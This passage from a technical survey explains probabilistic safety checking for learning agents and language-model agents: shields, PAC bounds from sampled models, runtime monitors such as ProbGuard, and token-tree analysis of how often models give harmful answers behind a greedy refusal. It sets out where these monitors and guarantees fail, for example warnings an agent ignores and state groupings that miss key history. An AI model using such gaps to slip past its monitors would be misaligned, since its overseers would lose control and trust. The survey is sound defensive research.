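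The first tree sorts states into four groups. In safe states every action is within the risk threshold, in critical states only some are, and in dangerous states none are. In unsafe states, the harm has already happened. In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle, and the tree classifies any state with a distance of 3 to 10 metres as critical. A second tree gives the actions allowed in critical states, and it requires the car to brake if the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.

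If the operator wants to know more, the program produces a third tree with the most likely ways in which the blocked action could lead to harm. It adds these one by one until their total probability exceeds the threshold. On a frozen lake with a threshold of 0.075, for example, the tree for one blocked move shows ways of falling into a hole whose probabilities add up to 0.08.

For a car with variable speed on a three-lane road, the shield's table has 232,216 entries. A single decision tree has 555 nodes, while splitting it into two levels gives a first-level tree with 57 nodes and second-level trees with 45 on average. For the simplest road, with two lanes and a fixed speed, a single tree needs only seven nodes, so there is little to gain from splitting it.

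The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, but they are small partly because people supply concepts such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measured only the trees' size and have not yet tested whether people understand them.

Their method explains shields that always treat a given state the same way. The online and offline shields of Heck and colleagues would be harder to explain because their decisions can depend on what they allowed earlier. At site 2, for example, such a shield might block the reckless action only because it had already allowed the same action at site 1, a reason that can't be found by looking at site 2 alone.

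## Guarantees when the model is estimated from data

Developers usually have to estimate a model's probabilities from samples, and small errors can matter a lot. Volk and colleagues show this with the Orchard game. With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, and players who always pick the best fruit win with probability 0.6314. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36, the best chance of winning ranges from 0.4315 to 0.7961, and the die affects the outcome much more than the players' decisions do.

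Volk and colleagues chose this range for illustration. Establishing it from data for all six faces, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,300 rolls of a fair die.

### From samples to intervals

Suppose a developer doesn't know the outcome probabilities of the action "fast" in the running example and tries it 10,000 times. It leads to "done" 8,900 times, back to "work" 1,000 times and to "harm" 100 times. The obvious estimate of the probability of harm is 0.01, but a true probability of 0.009 or 0.011 could easily have produced a similar count.

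*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard statistical method. The upper end of the interval for harm is the probability of harm at which the chance of seeing 100 or fewer harms is τ/2, and the lower end is the probability at which the chance of seeing 100 or more is τ/2. Whatever the true probability is, an interval computed this way contains it with probability at least 1 − τ.

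The developer wants all three intervals to be right at once with 95% confidence, and so sets τ to 0.05/3.

| Next state | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| harm | 0.01 | 0.0078 to 0.0126 |
| work | 0.1 | 0.0929 to 0.1074 |
| done | 0.89 | 0.8823 to 0.8974 |

These ranges turn the model into an interval MDP. Any guarantee computed from it is a PAC guarantee, which gives a bound on the risk and a confidence that the bound is true. If the samples happen to be unrepresentative, the true probabilities may lie outside the intervals and the bound may be false. The same caution applies to Markov chains learned from the logs of language-model agents.

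A large model needs many intervals, but their number has a limited effect on their width. With 4,624 states and four actions, there are about 86 million possible transitions, so τ has to be 0.05 divided by 86 million. For a transition that never occurred in the samples, the interval's width grows with the logarithm of 1/τ, so it is only about six times as wide as it would be if it were the only interval needed.

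### Solving against the worst case

To find the worst case, the checker runs value iteration with one extra step. For each action, it picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. It starts every next state at its lower end, which in the example uses up 0.9830 of the total probability. It then gives the remaining 0.0170 to the worst next states first. "Harm" takes 0.0048 and reaches its upper end, and "work" takes the other 0.0122. For an agent that always chooses "fast", the worst-case probability of harm is therefore the solution of

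x = 0.0126 + 0.1051x,

which is 0.0141. The most favourable probabilities give 0.0086, and the true value is 0.0111. The developer can now claim with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.02. Whether it is at most 0.012 remains open until there are more samples.

This calculation can be too pessimistic because it picks the worst probabilities separately in every state. In Orchard, the calculation can load the die towards apples once the apple tree is empty and towards pears once the pear tree is empty. A real die has the same bias throughout the game, so the range of winning probabilities would be narrower than 0.4315 to 0.7961. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general when the unknown probabilities in different states depend on each other.

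### How errors grow with the horizon

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, bound the effect of estimation errors with a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Suppose that, for every state and action, the estimated and true models differ by at most α in the probability they give to any set of next states. The lemma then limits the error in the probability of harm within H steps:

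1. Run both models side by side from the same state, with the same policy.
2. As long as the two runs agree, one can draw their next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most α.
3. After H steps, the runs have therefore separated with probability at most Hα.
4. If they have not separated, either both contain harm or neither does.

The two probabilities of harm within H steps therefore differ by at most Hα. With α = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01 over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. Since α shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, a horizon ten times as long requires about 100 times as many samples for the same bound.

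With no limit on the number of steps, a tiny α can have a large effect. Each second, the monitoring agent from the section on tools caused harm with probability 10⁻⁷ and finished safely with the same probability, so its total risk was 0.5. If the true values are 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total risk is 0.75, although α is only 5 × 10⁻⁸.

### Testing for rare harm

A developer could skip the model and run the finished agent many times. If the true probability of harm per trial is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so roughly 3/p trials without harm support an upper bound of p at 95% confidence. If exactly one trial ends in harm, the developer needs about 4.7/p trials for the same bound.

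| Bound on the probability of harm | Trials needed if none ends in harm | Trials needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,740 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |
| one in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last row corresponds to the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures. Three billion hours of testing would take a single system about 340,000 years. The trials must also resemble the agent's real use, and the result no longer applies if the agent or its environment changes after deployment.

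A model can greatly reduce the number of tests needed if harm requires several failures. Suppose harm occurs only if three barriers fail one after another, each with probability 0.01. The developer tests each barrier 10,000 times and sees 100 failures each time. The upper end of each interval is 0.0126, as before, so the probability that all three fail is at most 0.0126³, or about two in a million. Direct testing would take about 1.5 million harm-free trials to support this bound, compared with 30,000 barrier tests.

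The saving depends on assuming that the barriers fail independently. If a single cause can disable all three, the true risk could be as high as 0.01, and testing each barrier separately would not reveal it.

### Robust shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval MDPs to build shields for environments with unknown probabilities. The shield's budget is the probability of a violation that it may still allow. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal only if the average of these budgets stays within the current one, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. Each next state's budget must be at least that state's lowest achievable worst-case risk, so the agent can always continue.

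In the example with two sites and a limit of 0.5, the shield lacked information about the other site, which these budgets provide. An agent that is reckless only at site 1 can now submit a budget of 1 for site 1 and 0 for site 2, which averages 0.5. An agent that is reckless at both sites would need a budget of 1 for each, which the shield rejects because the average exceeds the limit.

Now suppose the samples show only that the agent goes to each site with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A budget of 1 for site 1 could then contribute 0.6 to the total, so the agent has to reduce the budget to 5/6, which means it may be reckless at site 1 with probability at most 5/6. More samples narrow the interval and bring this limit closer to 1.

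Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts respects the limit in every model within the intervals. They also prove that, up to a numerical error, the best policy the shield accepts earns at least as much as the best safe policy. This second result doesn't hold for their program, because it raises the budget of every next state by the same amount instead of letting the agent choose the budgets freely. In the example with two sites and known probabilities, each site would get 0.5, so the program would interfere with an agent that is reckless only at site 1.

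They tested the shields in six small environments.

| Environment | States in the shield's model | Requirement | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, variant | 2,222 | keep a danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs | 225 | never enter a bomb square | 0.5 |
| Grid with bombs and medics | 4,950 | after a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay there | 0.99 |
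| Pac-Man | 4,624 | avoid the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pac-Man on slippery ground | 4,624 | avoid the ghost | 0.5 |

The program collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, using a simulator that it could start in any state. For Pac-Man, 20,000 samples per combination amounts to about 92 million samples per action.

With few samples, the robust shields were conservative and the agents received lower rewards. In slippery Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the agents' rewards came close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities, and the measured safety stayed above the required level. Agents using a shield built from the estimates alone, without intervals, often received high rewards, but their safety frequently fell below the required level with small and medium samples.

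The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes in each of three training runs, and even 45 episodes without a violation would support a limit no lower than about 6.4%. That is above the 5% limit in Pac-Man and the 1% limit in the grid with medics. In the other four environments, the limit allows half of all episodes to violate the requirement, which is far too many for a safety case.

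### Shields with a recovery policy

Goodall and Belardinelli's shields can learn while the agent acts, without a simulator that can be started in any state. They enforce regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can detect after finitely many steps. One such property requires the agent to reach a medic within ten steps of hitting a bomb.

The method trains a task policy and a recovery policy, which tries only to avoid violations. At step t, the shield computes the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the recovery policy. If this risk is below a threshold εₜ, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. The thresholds for all steps add up to at most the overall limit ε, so small risks cannot accumulate as they do behind a shield with a fixed threshold.

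In the running example with a limit of 0.02, one suitable series of thresholds begins with 0.0122 and 0.0030. The action "fast" has a risk of 0.01 if the agent is careful afterwards, so the shield allows it at the first step and blocks it from then on. This keeps the total risk at 0.01.

By Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the recovery policy's own risk at the start is below ε. As stated, this does not hold in every case. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each of two steps has a threshold of 0.05. The first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.08, so the recovery policy takes over but runs the same risk. At the second step, the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.04, although a harmless one is available. The total risk is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.04, or about 0.117. The developer can fix this by making the thresholds add up to ε minus the recovery policy's risk at the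 start. If that risk is close to zero, the correction changes little.

For unknown environments, a model-based version estimates the transition probabilities from counts, and a model-free version learns the risk of each action directly. The table shows the share of safe episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten training runs. The agent without a shield used ordinary Q-learning, which ignores safety.

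| Task | Required | No shield | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming: never let the buffer run empty | 0.96 | 0 | 0.961 | 0.985 |
| Bridge: avoid lava | 0.95 | 0.368 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Large grid: avoid bombs | 0.99 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Large grid: stay one more step after hitting a bomb | 0.99 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Large grid: reach a medic after hitting a bomb | 0.99 | 0 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
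| Small Pac-Man: avoid the ghost | 0.99 | 0.396 | 0.894 | 0.984 |

Both versions made the agents much safer, but the agents often fell short of the required level of safety. For the large grid, Goodall and Belardinelli give the requirement as 0.99 where they report the results but as 0.975 where they describe the environment. Only one of the six results for that grid falls short of 0.975.

Pac-Man, with 8,124 states, was the hardest task. The model-free agent met the ghost in 10.6% of episodes, about ten times the limit. The model-based agent met it in 1.6% but collected the food in only 6%. When Goodall and Belardinelli gave the shield the true probabilities, 99.7% of episodes were safe and the agent almost always got the food. The difficulty therefore comes from learning the risks rather than from the shield's design.

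The guarantee for the model-based version assumes that the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of visits grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the horizon of the check and ε′ the permitted error. Media streaming has only 20 states and two actions, but with the experiments' settings of H = 5 and ε′ = 0.0005, the formula in the proof gives more than a billion visits for each state and action. At about 1,300 steps per second, a training run of several hours takes far too few steps to meet this requirement, so the measured results are still informative but the theorem does not apply to them.

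Goodall and Belardinelli also tried the method on the Atari game Seaquest, replacing the table of probabilities with a neural network that predicts future images. One rule was to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield reduced the rate of violations from 0.0018 to 0.00025 without lowering the score. However, the threshold was 0.01 at every step and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds add up to far more than one and give no guarantee for a whole episode.

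### Objectives without a time limit

Some properties are impossible to learn reliably from any fixed number of samples. For example, suppose an agent has two buttons. With a tiny probability q, the first leads to "done" and the second to "harm"; otherwise, each returns the agent to the start. Pressing the first button forever almost surely finishes the task, while pressing the second forever almost surely causes harm.

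The agent doesn't know which button is which, and it may try each one N times before it commits. If q is much smaller than 1/N, both buttons will very probably return it to the start every time, so it has to guess. This happens for some values of q however large N is, so no N that depends only on the size of the model and the desired error and confidence is enough.

A deadline of H steps removes the problem, because the bad button then causes harm with probability at most Hq. If N is large enough compared with H, either q is large enough for the difference to show in the samples, or q is so small that the wrong choice is unlikely to cause harm before the deadline.

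Yang, Littman and Carbin showed in 2021 that this limit is general. Without extra knowledge about the environment, there is no PAC guarantee for LTL objectives that can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps, including "eventually done" and "never harm". Goodall and Belardinelli supply this knowledge by assuming a known horizon H such that, if an action's eventual risk reaches the threshold, its risk within H steps does too. With a threshold of 0.01, the monitoring agent would need an H of about 100,000 steps, whereas their small environments used 2 to 20.

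### Transitions that never occurred in the samples

If the agent with the two buttons knew which transitions are possible, it could tell the buttons apart without samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples can't provide this knowledge. A transition that never occurred in n samples may still have a small positive probability, so its interval always extends above zero. For an agent that runs forever, the worst case then includes a small risk of harm at every step, which makes harm certain eventually.

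A common remedy is to assume a minimum probability for every transition. Suppose the developer knows that every transition in the Pac-Man model has a probability of at least 0.01. If an action leads to the same next state in all of about 2,200 samples, the developer can rule out any other next state, at the confidence level used above for 86 million intervals. If the minimum is one in a million, the same conclusion takes about 22 million samples for each state and action. The minimum itself has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

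Sometimes a developer can list the possible environments instead. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) gives the example of treating two groups of patients who respond differently but whom doctors can't tell apart. Raskin and Sankur model this as a list of MDPs with the same states and actions, and look for one policy that meets the requirement in all of them. The environment stays the same throughout a run, so the policy can learn from what it observes.

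Suppose a harmless test is positive with probability 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2. Each group needs a different treatment, and the doctor can treat only once. If the doctor goes by the majority of 101 tests, the probability of choosing the wrong treatment is 0.02. With 1,001 tests, it is below one in a billion, but no number of tests makes it zero. A cure is therefore possible limit-surely but not almost surely, even though the two guarantees coincide for a single finite MDP. Raskin and Sankur note that sure and almost-sure guarantees still coincide for invariants.

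Such a list can also express doubt about which transitions exist. Suppose one of two bridges is broken and a signpost shows which one. A single model that allows a fall from either bridge would rule out both. With a separate environment for each case, the policy can use the signpost to choose the intact bridge. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) uses the fact that observations can remove candidates from the list but never add them back. For almost-sure guarantees, the exact probabilities again don't matter.

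With a fixed number of environments, a checker can decide in polynomial time whether an almost-sure guarantee is achievable. If the number of environments can grow, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. The number can grow quickly, since ten doubtful transitions, each of which may or may not exist, give 1,024 environments. Quantitative guarantees are harder than almost-sure ones even when the number is fixed. Raskin and Sankur prove that finding a policy with a stated probability of success in each environment is NP-hard with only two environments.

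## Studies of language models and language-model agents

The policies in the experiments described so far chose among a handful of actions. A language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each choice depends on all the preceding text. Text generation is still a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) define a chain that starts at the prompt and adds one token at each step, with the model's next-token probabilities as the transition probabilities.

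Because the state contains the entire history, the next step can't depend on anything else. But every step makes the text longer, so no state ever recurs, and the chain is a tree that quickly becomes very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible texts of two tokens and about 4 × 10³⁷ of eight.

Suppose a user asks a model to delete some audit logs, and the model answers in two tokens. Agreeing would be harmful. The first token is "No" with probability 0.9, "Yes" with 0.08 and something else with 0.02. After "No", the second token is a full stop with probability 0.95, "problem" with 0.04 and something else with 0.01. The model therefore agrees with probability at least 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.116, but a test that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would record the refusal "No." every time.

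### Every text has positive probability

The last layer of a language model gives each token i a score zᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has positive probability after every text. The probability of a whole answer is a product of such numbers, so it is positive too. By the earlier argument about invariants, a model that samples without restrictions can't avoid any given harmful text surely, or even almost surely, if the text fits within the length limit.

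The probability can still be negligible. A 50-token text in which each token has probability 0.001 has probability 10⁻¹⁵⁰. But a text with probability one in a million would appear about a thousand times in a billion answers, so the safety claim has to be quantitative.

In practice, some tokens get probability zero, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds exp(−104) to zero and many systems sample only from the most likely tokens. But neither mechanism excludes tokens based on whether they are harmful. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible answer per prompt, which a developer can check by generating it. If the developer correctly judges that the answer is harmless, the model is certain to answer that prompt harmlessly.

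Other systems place hard restrictions outside the language model instead of estimating probabilities. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of tool calls into logic and blocks any token that would break them. In its tests on retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance to the rules from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks completed also rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C makes the model generate a permitted call rather than only rejecting the forbidden one. AgentVerify, also in the survey, treats the language model as a component that might output anything and checks the program around it. Neither guarantee depends on the model's probabilities, but both cover only what the rules can express. Rules can require an identity check before a refund, for example, but can't rule out deception.

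### Checking the most likely continuations

To compute a probability of harm, a checker has to cut the tree down. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, present a tool called LLMChecker that does this in five steps:

1. Ask the language model for the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the most likely tokens until their total reaches a threshold α, but never more than k tokens.
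3. Send the remaining probability to a final state that stands for all other continuations.
4. Repeat this for each new text until it has L new tokens.
5. Score every text with a program, for example one that counts gendered words, and let Storm check a PCTL formula about the scores.

The table shows some of the results. The first prompt was "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15, and the property was that the text comes to lean towards male terms. The second prompt was the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, with α = 0.9 and k = 5, and the property was that the continuation closely matches the original. L was 5 for both.

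| Prompt | Model | States | Time to build and check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.0365 |
| Player | Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.0003 |
| Player | Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 |
| Player | Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 |
| *Lolita* | Gemma-2B | 1,843 | 1.5 minutes | 0.06 |
| *Lolita* | Gemma-7B | 1,823 | 2.3 minutes | 0.33 |

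Five tokens, or about four words, took more than half a day for Mistral. The size of the tree depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability. Gemma-7B's tree for the first prompt has only 94 states because the model concentrated its probability on very few next tokens. According to Gross and colleagues, its output for this prompt wasn't useful, so its result of zero isn't evidence that the model is unbiased.

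These probabilities are lower bounds, as in partial exploration, because the tool doesn't analyze the continuations it drops. If the kept tokens cover exactly 80% of the probability at each of five steps, the tree covers 0.8⁵, or 33%. Mistral's true probability could then be anywhere between 0.0365 and about 0.71. The gap may be much smaller in practice. In one comparison, with Gemma-2B generating two new tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 but the probability only from 0.004 to 0.005.

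Each result also applies to only one prompt. Gross and colleagues found that male terms were much more probable when they replaced "player" with "athlete" or "champ" than when they replaced it with "contestant" or "jock".

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

Kapoor and colleagues cut the tree in the same way to measure how likely a model is to give a harmful answer when its greedy answer is a refusal. Their method, bounded continuation analysis, uses a second language model to judge each text at the end of the tree as harmful or safe, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, with α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, so each tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 final texts.

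| Model | Harmful greedy answers | Harmful probability in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 |

The four models look equally safe on the greedy test, but Mistral's harmful probability is about 100 times Llama's. A user who samples answers from Mistral instead of taking the most likely one could expect about one in five to start out harmful.

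The low figures may be underestimates because the trees leave out some continuations. If the kept tokens cover at least α of the probability at each of L steps, the tree covers at least α^L of the total probability, which here is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. Harmful texts outside the tree could therefore add at most 0.077, so Llama's true figure could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.079, still clearly below Mistral's.

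But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the bound fails if the limit of k tokens is reached before their total probability reaches α. With k = 2, this happens whenever the two most likely tokens cover less than 99%. If they cover 90% at each step, the tree covers only 43% of the continuations. Gross and colleagues found that the Gemma models needed three tokens on average to pass 90%, but they used different prompts, and refusals may be more predictable than ordinary text. The four numbers are only lower bounds unless the share of continuations that each tree covers is known.

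In the audit-log example, α = 0.95 and k = 2 would keep "No" and "Yes" as first tokens. After "No", the full stop alone reaches 0.95, so the tree drops "No problem", which is harmful and has probability 0.036. If a full stop follows "Yes" with probability 0.97, the tree contains "No." with probability 0.855 and "Yes." with probability 0.0776. The developer can conclude that the probability of agreeing is between 0.0776 and 0.145, as long as they keep track of the missing probability of 0.0674.

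The results also depend on the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which was one of the four models Kapoor and colleagues tested. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts would give a harmful probability of 0.005 to a model that is never harmful. Three of the models scored below that, so their ranking could easily be due to the judge's errors. Mistral's 0.211 is much harder to explain this way.

To check the method, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers to each of 540 prompts per model, all variants of 30 of the requests, and had a different model judge them. Prompts with a higher harmful probability in the tree also tended to produce harmful answers more often. The rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of prompts were identical. The method is therefore useful for choosing which prompts to test further, but it is not a substitute for measuring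 the rate of harmful answers by sampling.

The agreement isn't closer perhaps partly because eight tokens cover only the opening of an answer. A model can begin to comply and then stop, or refuse and then comply. Longer trees require much more computation because each added token can double the number of texts. Sampling whole answers avoids this problem and, if the judge is reliable, also gives an upper bound.

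### Grouping an agent's states

A tree of texts is impractical for an agent that runs for a long time. A developer also can't estimate its transition probabilities by counting if each state occurs only once. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long, which gives at most eight states.

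ProbGuard converts recorded runs, or traces, into sequences of these states and counts the transitions. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives a probability of 0.168. ProbGuard then adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so none gets probability zero just because it doesn't appear in the traces. For each state, PRISM computes the probability that an agent starting there stays safe. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability for its current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. With 16 states, a lookup takes about 28 milliseconds.

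Wang and colleagues tested two ways for ProbGuard to intervene while an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini did simulated household tasks. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
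| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting makes the agent much safer, mostly by preventing it from finishing anything. The warning is a better balance, removing about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour while keeping four fifths of the completed tasks. Even so, 14% of outcomes were unsafe with a threshold of 0.9. The threshold determines when to warn the agent but doesn't limit the risk to 10%, because the agent can ignore the warning and the prediction may be wrong.

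The second test used Apollo, a driving system built from neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. At a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and there were no false alarms in safe traffic. In two scenarios, the warning came less than half a second ahead, too late to be of much use. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe case.

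### What ProbGuard's guarantee covers

ProbGuard has a PAC guarantee that the computed probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. Wang and colleagues calculate that meeting this guarantee for the household models, with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, takes between 530 and about 100,000 traces. They used 30 per task and say they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not certifying the models.

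The driving models would need far more traces, because the car stays in the same state with a probability above 99.9% at each step and makes some transitions with a probability below 10⁻⁵. Tiny errors in estimating these rare probabilities can change the long-run risk completely, as they did for the agent that monitors a machine. Wang and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee for driving, which needs 185 to 1,016 traces. It covers only the property that ProbGuard checks, and it treats transitions that never occurred in the traces as impossible, which is a strong assumption for rare accidents.

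More traces can't correct a bad choice of states. Suppose that in half of all runs someone asks the household robot to fetch a parcel. In these runs it leaves the stove on for too long with probability 0.4, and in the others it never does. If the states don't record the request, the chain estimates a risk of 0.2 in every run. With a safety threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard would estimate a 0.8 probability of staying safe and not intervene, although the true probability in the runs with a parcel is 0.6. More traces would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise, but it would still be wrong in every run. Wang and colleagues exclude this kind of error from their guarantee.

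A related system, AgentGuard, learns an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and learns it while the agent is running. Dantas and colleagues report that it uses probabilistic model checking to test quantitative properties on this model. With an MDP, a checker can in principle also compute the worst case over all the agent's choices. But a model learned during operation starts with very little data, so its probabilities are least reliable early on.

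### Testing whether traces fit a Markov chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes testing the choice of states before relying on it. Its program, TraceToChain, automatically groups the steps of recorded runs into states using features such as the tool in use or an error code. It then fits a Markov chain that ends in success or failure and applies two tests.

TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The first checks whether the next state depends only on the current state or also on the one before. A model that uses both will always fit the traces at least as well, because it has more parameters. With five states, it has about 150 instead of 30. The test therefore uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each parameter. In this example, the larger model scores better only if its log-likelihood is higher by more than 120. The second test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov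 test, compares how many steps successful runs take in the traces and in the fitted chain.

The combined test accepted all 30 artificial data sets generated by a true Markov chain. In another 15 data sets, the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. The first test rejected all 15 of these, but the second rejected none. A Markov chain can therefore predict the time to success well even when the Markov assumption is false.

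The main experiment used seven sets of 400 traces, modelled on well-known agent frameworks. TraceToChain fitted a Markov chain to half of each set and predicted the share of runs in the other half that succeed within a given number of steps. The prediction was never off by more than 0.053. All the traces came from artificial Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, but not whether real agents behave like Markov chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states this limitation and names two benchmarks for real agents as the next step.

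Real agents may well pass the tests and still break the assumption in a way that matters for safety. The first test covers only the previous two states, so it could miss the effect of a parcel request twenty steps earlier. The second is based on when runs succeed, so it could miss a rare kind of harm.

Differences between tasks cause a similar problem. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.72 on every task has a 0.72⁵, or 0.19, probability of succeeding on all five attempts at a randomly chosen task. An agent that always succeeds on 72% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate, but its probability of five successes is 0.72. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests using the gap between the measured rate of five successes and the rate expected from independent attempts as a simple warning that one Markov chain doesn't describe all the runs.

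### Dividing the guarantee into layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* for checking an agent's instructions, surroundings and physical movements separately, instead of using a single model that has to cover all three. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it.

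- **The user layer** checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
- **The operational layer** checks whether the robot is allowed to act in the current situation. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- **The functional layer** controls the movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

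Each layer has a contract stating what the layer assumes and what it then guarantees with some probability. Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the relevant information becomes available at three different times. This argument is convincing for robots, but less so for an agent that only edits files and has no movements to control. They also accept that one component could do all three checks in sequence, in which case "three layers" describes when the checks happen more than how to build the system.

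The simplest way to combine the contracts is to add the failure probabilities, as in the earlier example of an agent and its monitor. If each of the three layers fails with probability 0.01, the system is safe with probability at least 0.97, however the failures are related. A more exact method multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works if the first does, and by the probability that the third works if both do.

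Another of the paper's formulas, which adds back the probabilities that two layers fail together, isn't a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers rely on the same language model and fail only together, with probability 0.1. The system is then safe with probability 0.9. The simple bound gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is correct but cautious. The formula adds 0.1 for each of the three pairs and gives 1. Adding back only two of the pairs gives 0.9 here and is always a valid lower bound. The mistake matters because layers that share a language model are likely to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues discuss this case and expect their bounds to be too pessimistic there, which is true of the simple bound.

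The paper doesn't test the architecture, and it lists estimating the probabilities as an open problem. Standard PAC theory assumes independent samples, but each step of an agent depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps from one run don't count as a thousand independent samples. Whole runs can still be independent if the developer restarts the same agent on randomly chosen tasks, though this takes many more steps for the same precision. The errors also add up across layers. If each layer's probability is known to within 0.02, the simple bound is uncertain by up to 0.06. Whenever the developer replaces the language model, they have to estimate all the probabilities again.

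### The length of the runs

Probabilistic checking of language-model agents is still rare. Of the 38 studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 13 use temporal logic but only ProbGuard uses a probabilistic model. The true number is somewhat higher, because a repeat of their search in September found ten earlier studies they had missed, including AgentGuard. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* mentions another system, TriCEGAR, which learns its model from traces.

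According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems also handle only short plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas fixing a real software bug in the benchmark SWE-bench can take hundreds. None of the studies they reviewed demonstrates model checking at that scale.

For token-level checks, the distance is much greater. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions of 100 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens. With α = 0.99, the bound on the tree's coverage falls below 1% after about 460 tokens. To cover 90% of the possible runs, a checker could discard at most 3.5 millionths of the probability at each token, and even with only two choices per token the tree would have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ final texts. Grouping the states avoids this growth, and a chain with 32 states is just as easy to check for 30,000 steps as for five. But whether the result applies to the agent then depends on whether those 32 states record what its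 next action depends on, and nobody has yet shown this for a language-model agent on long tasks.

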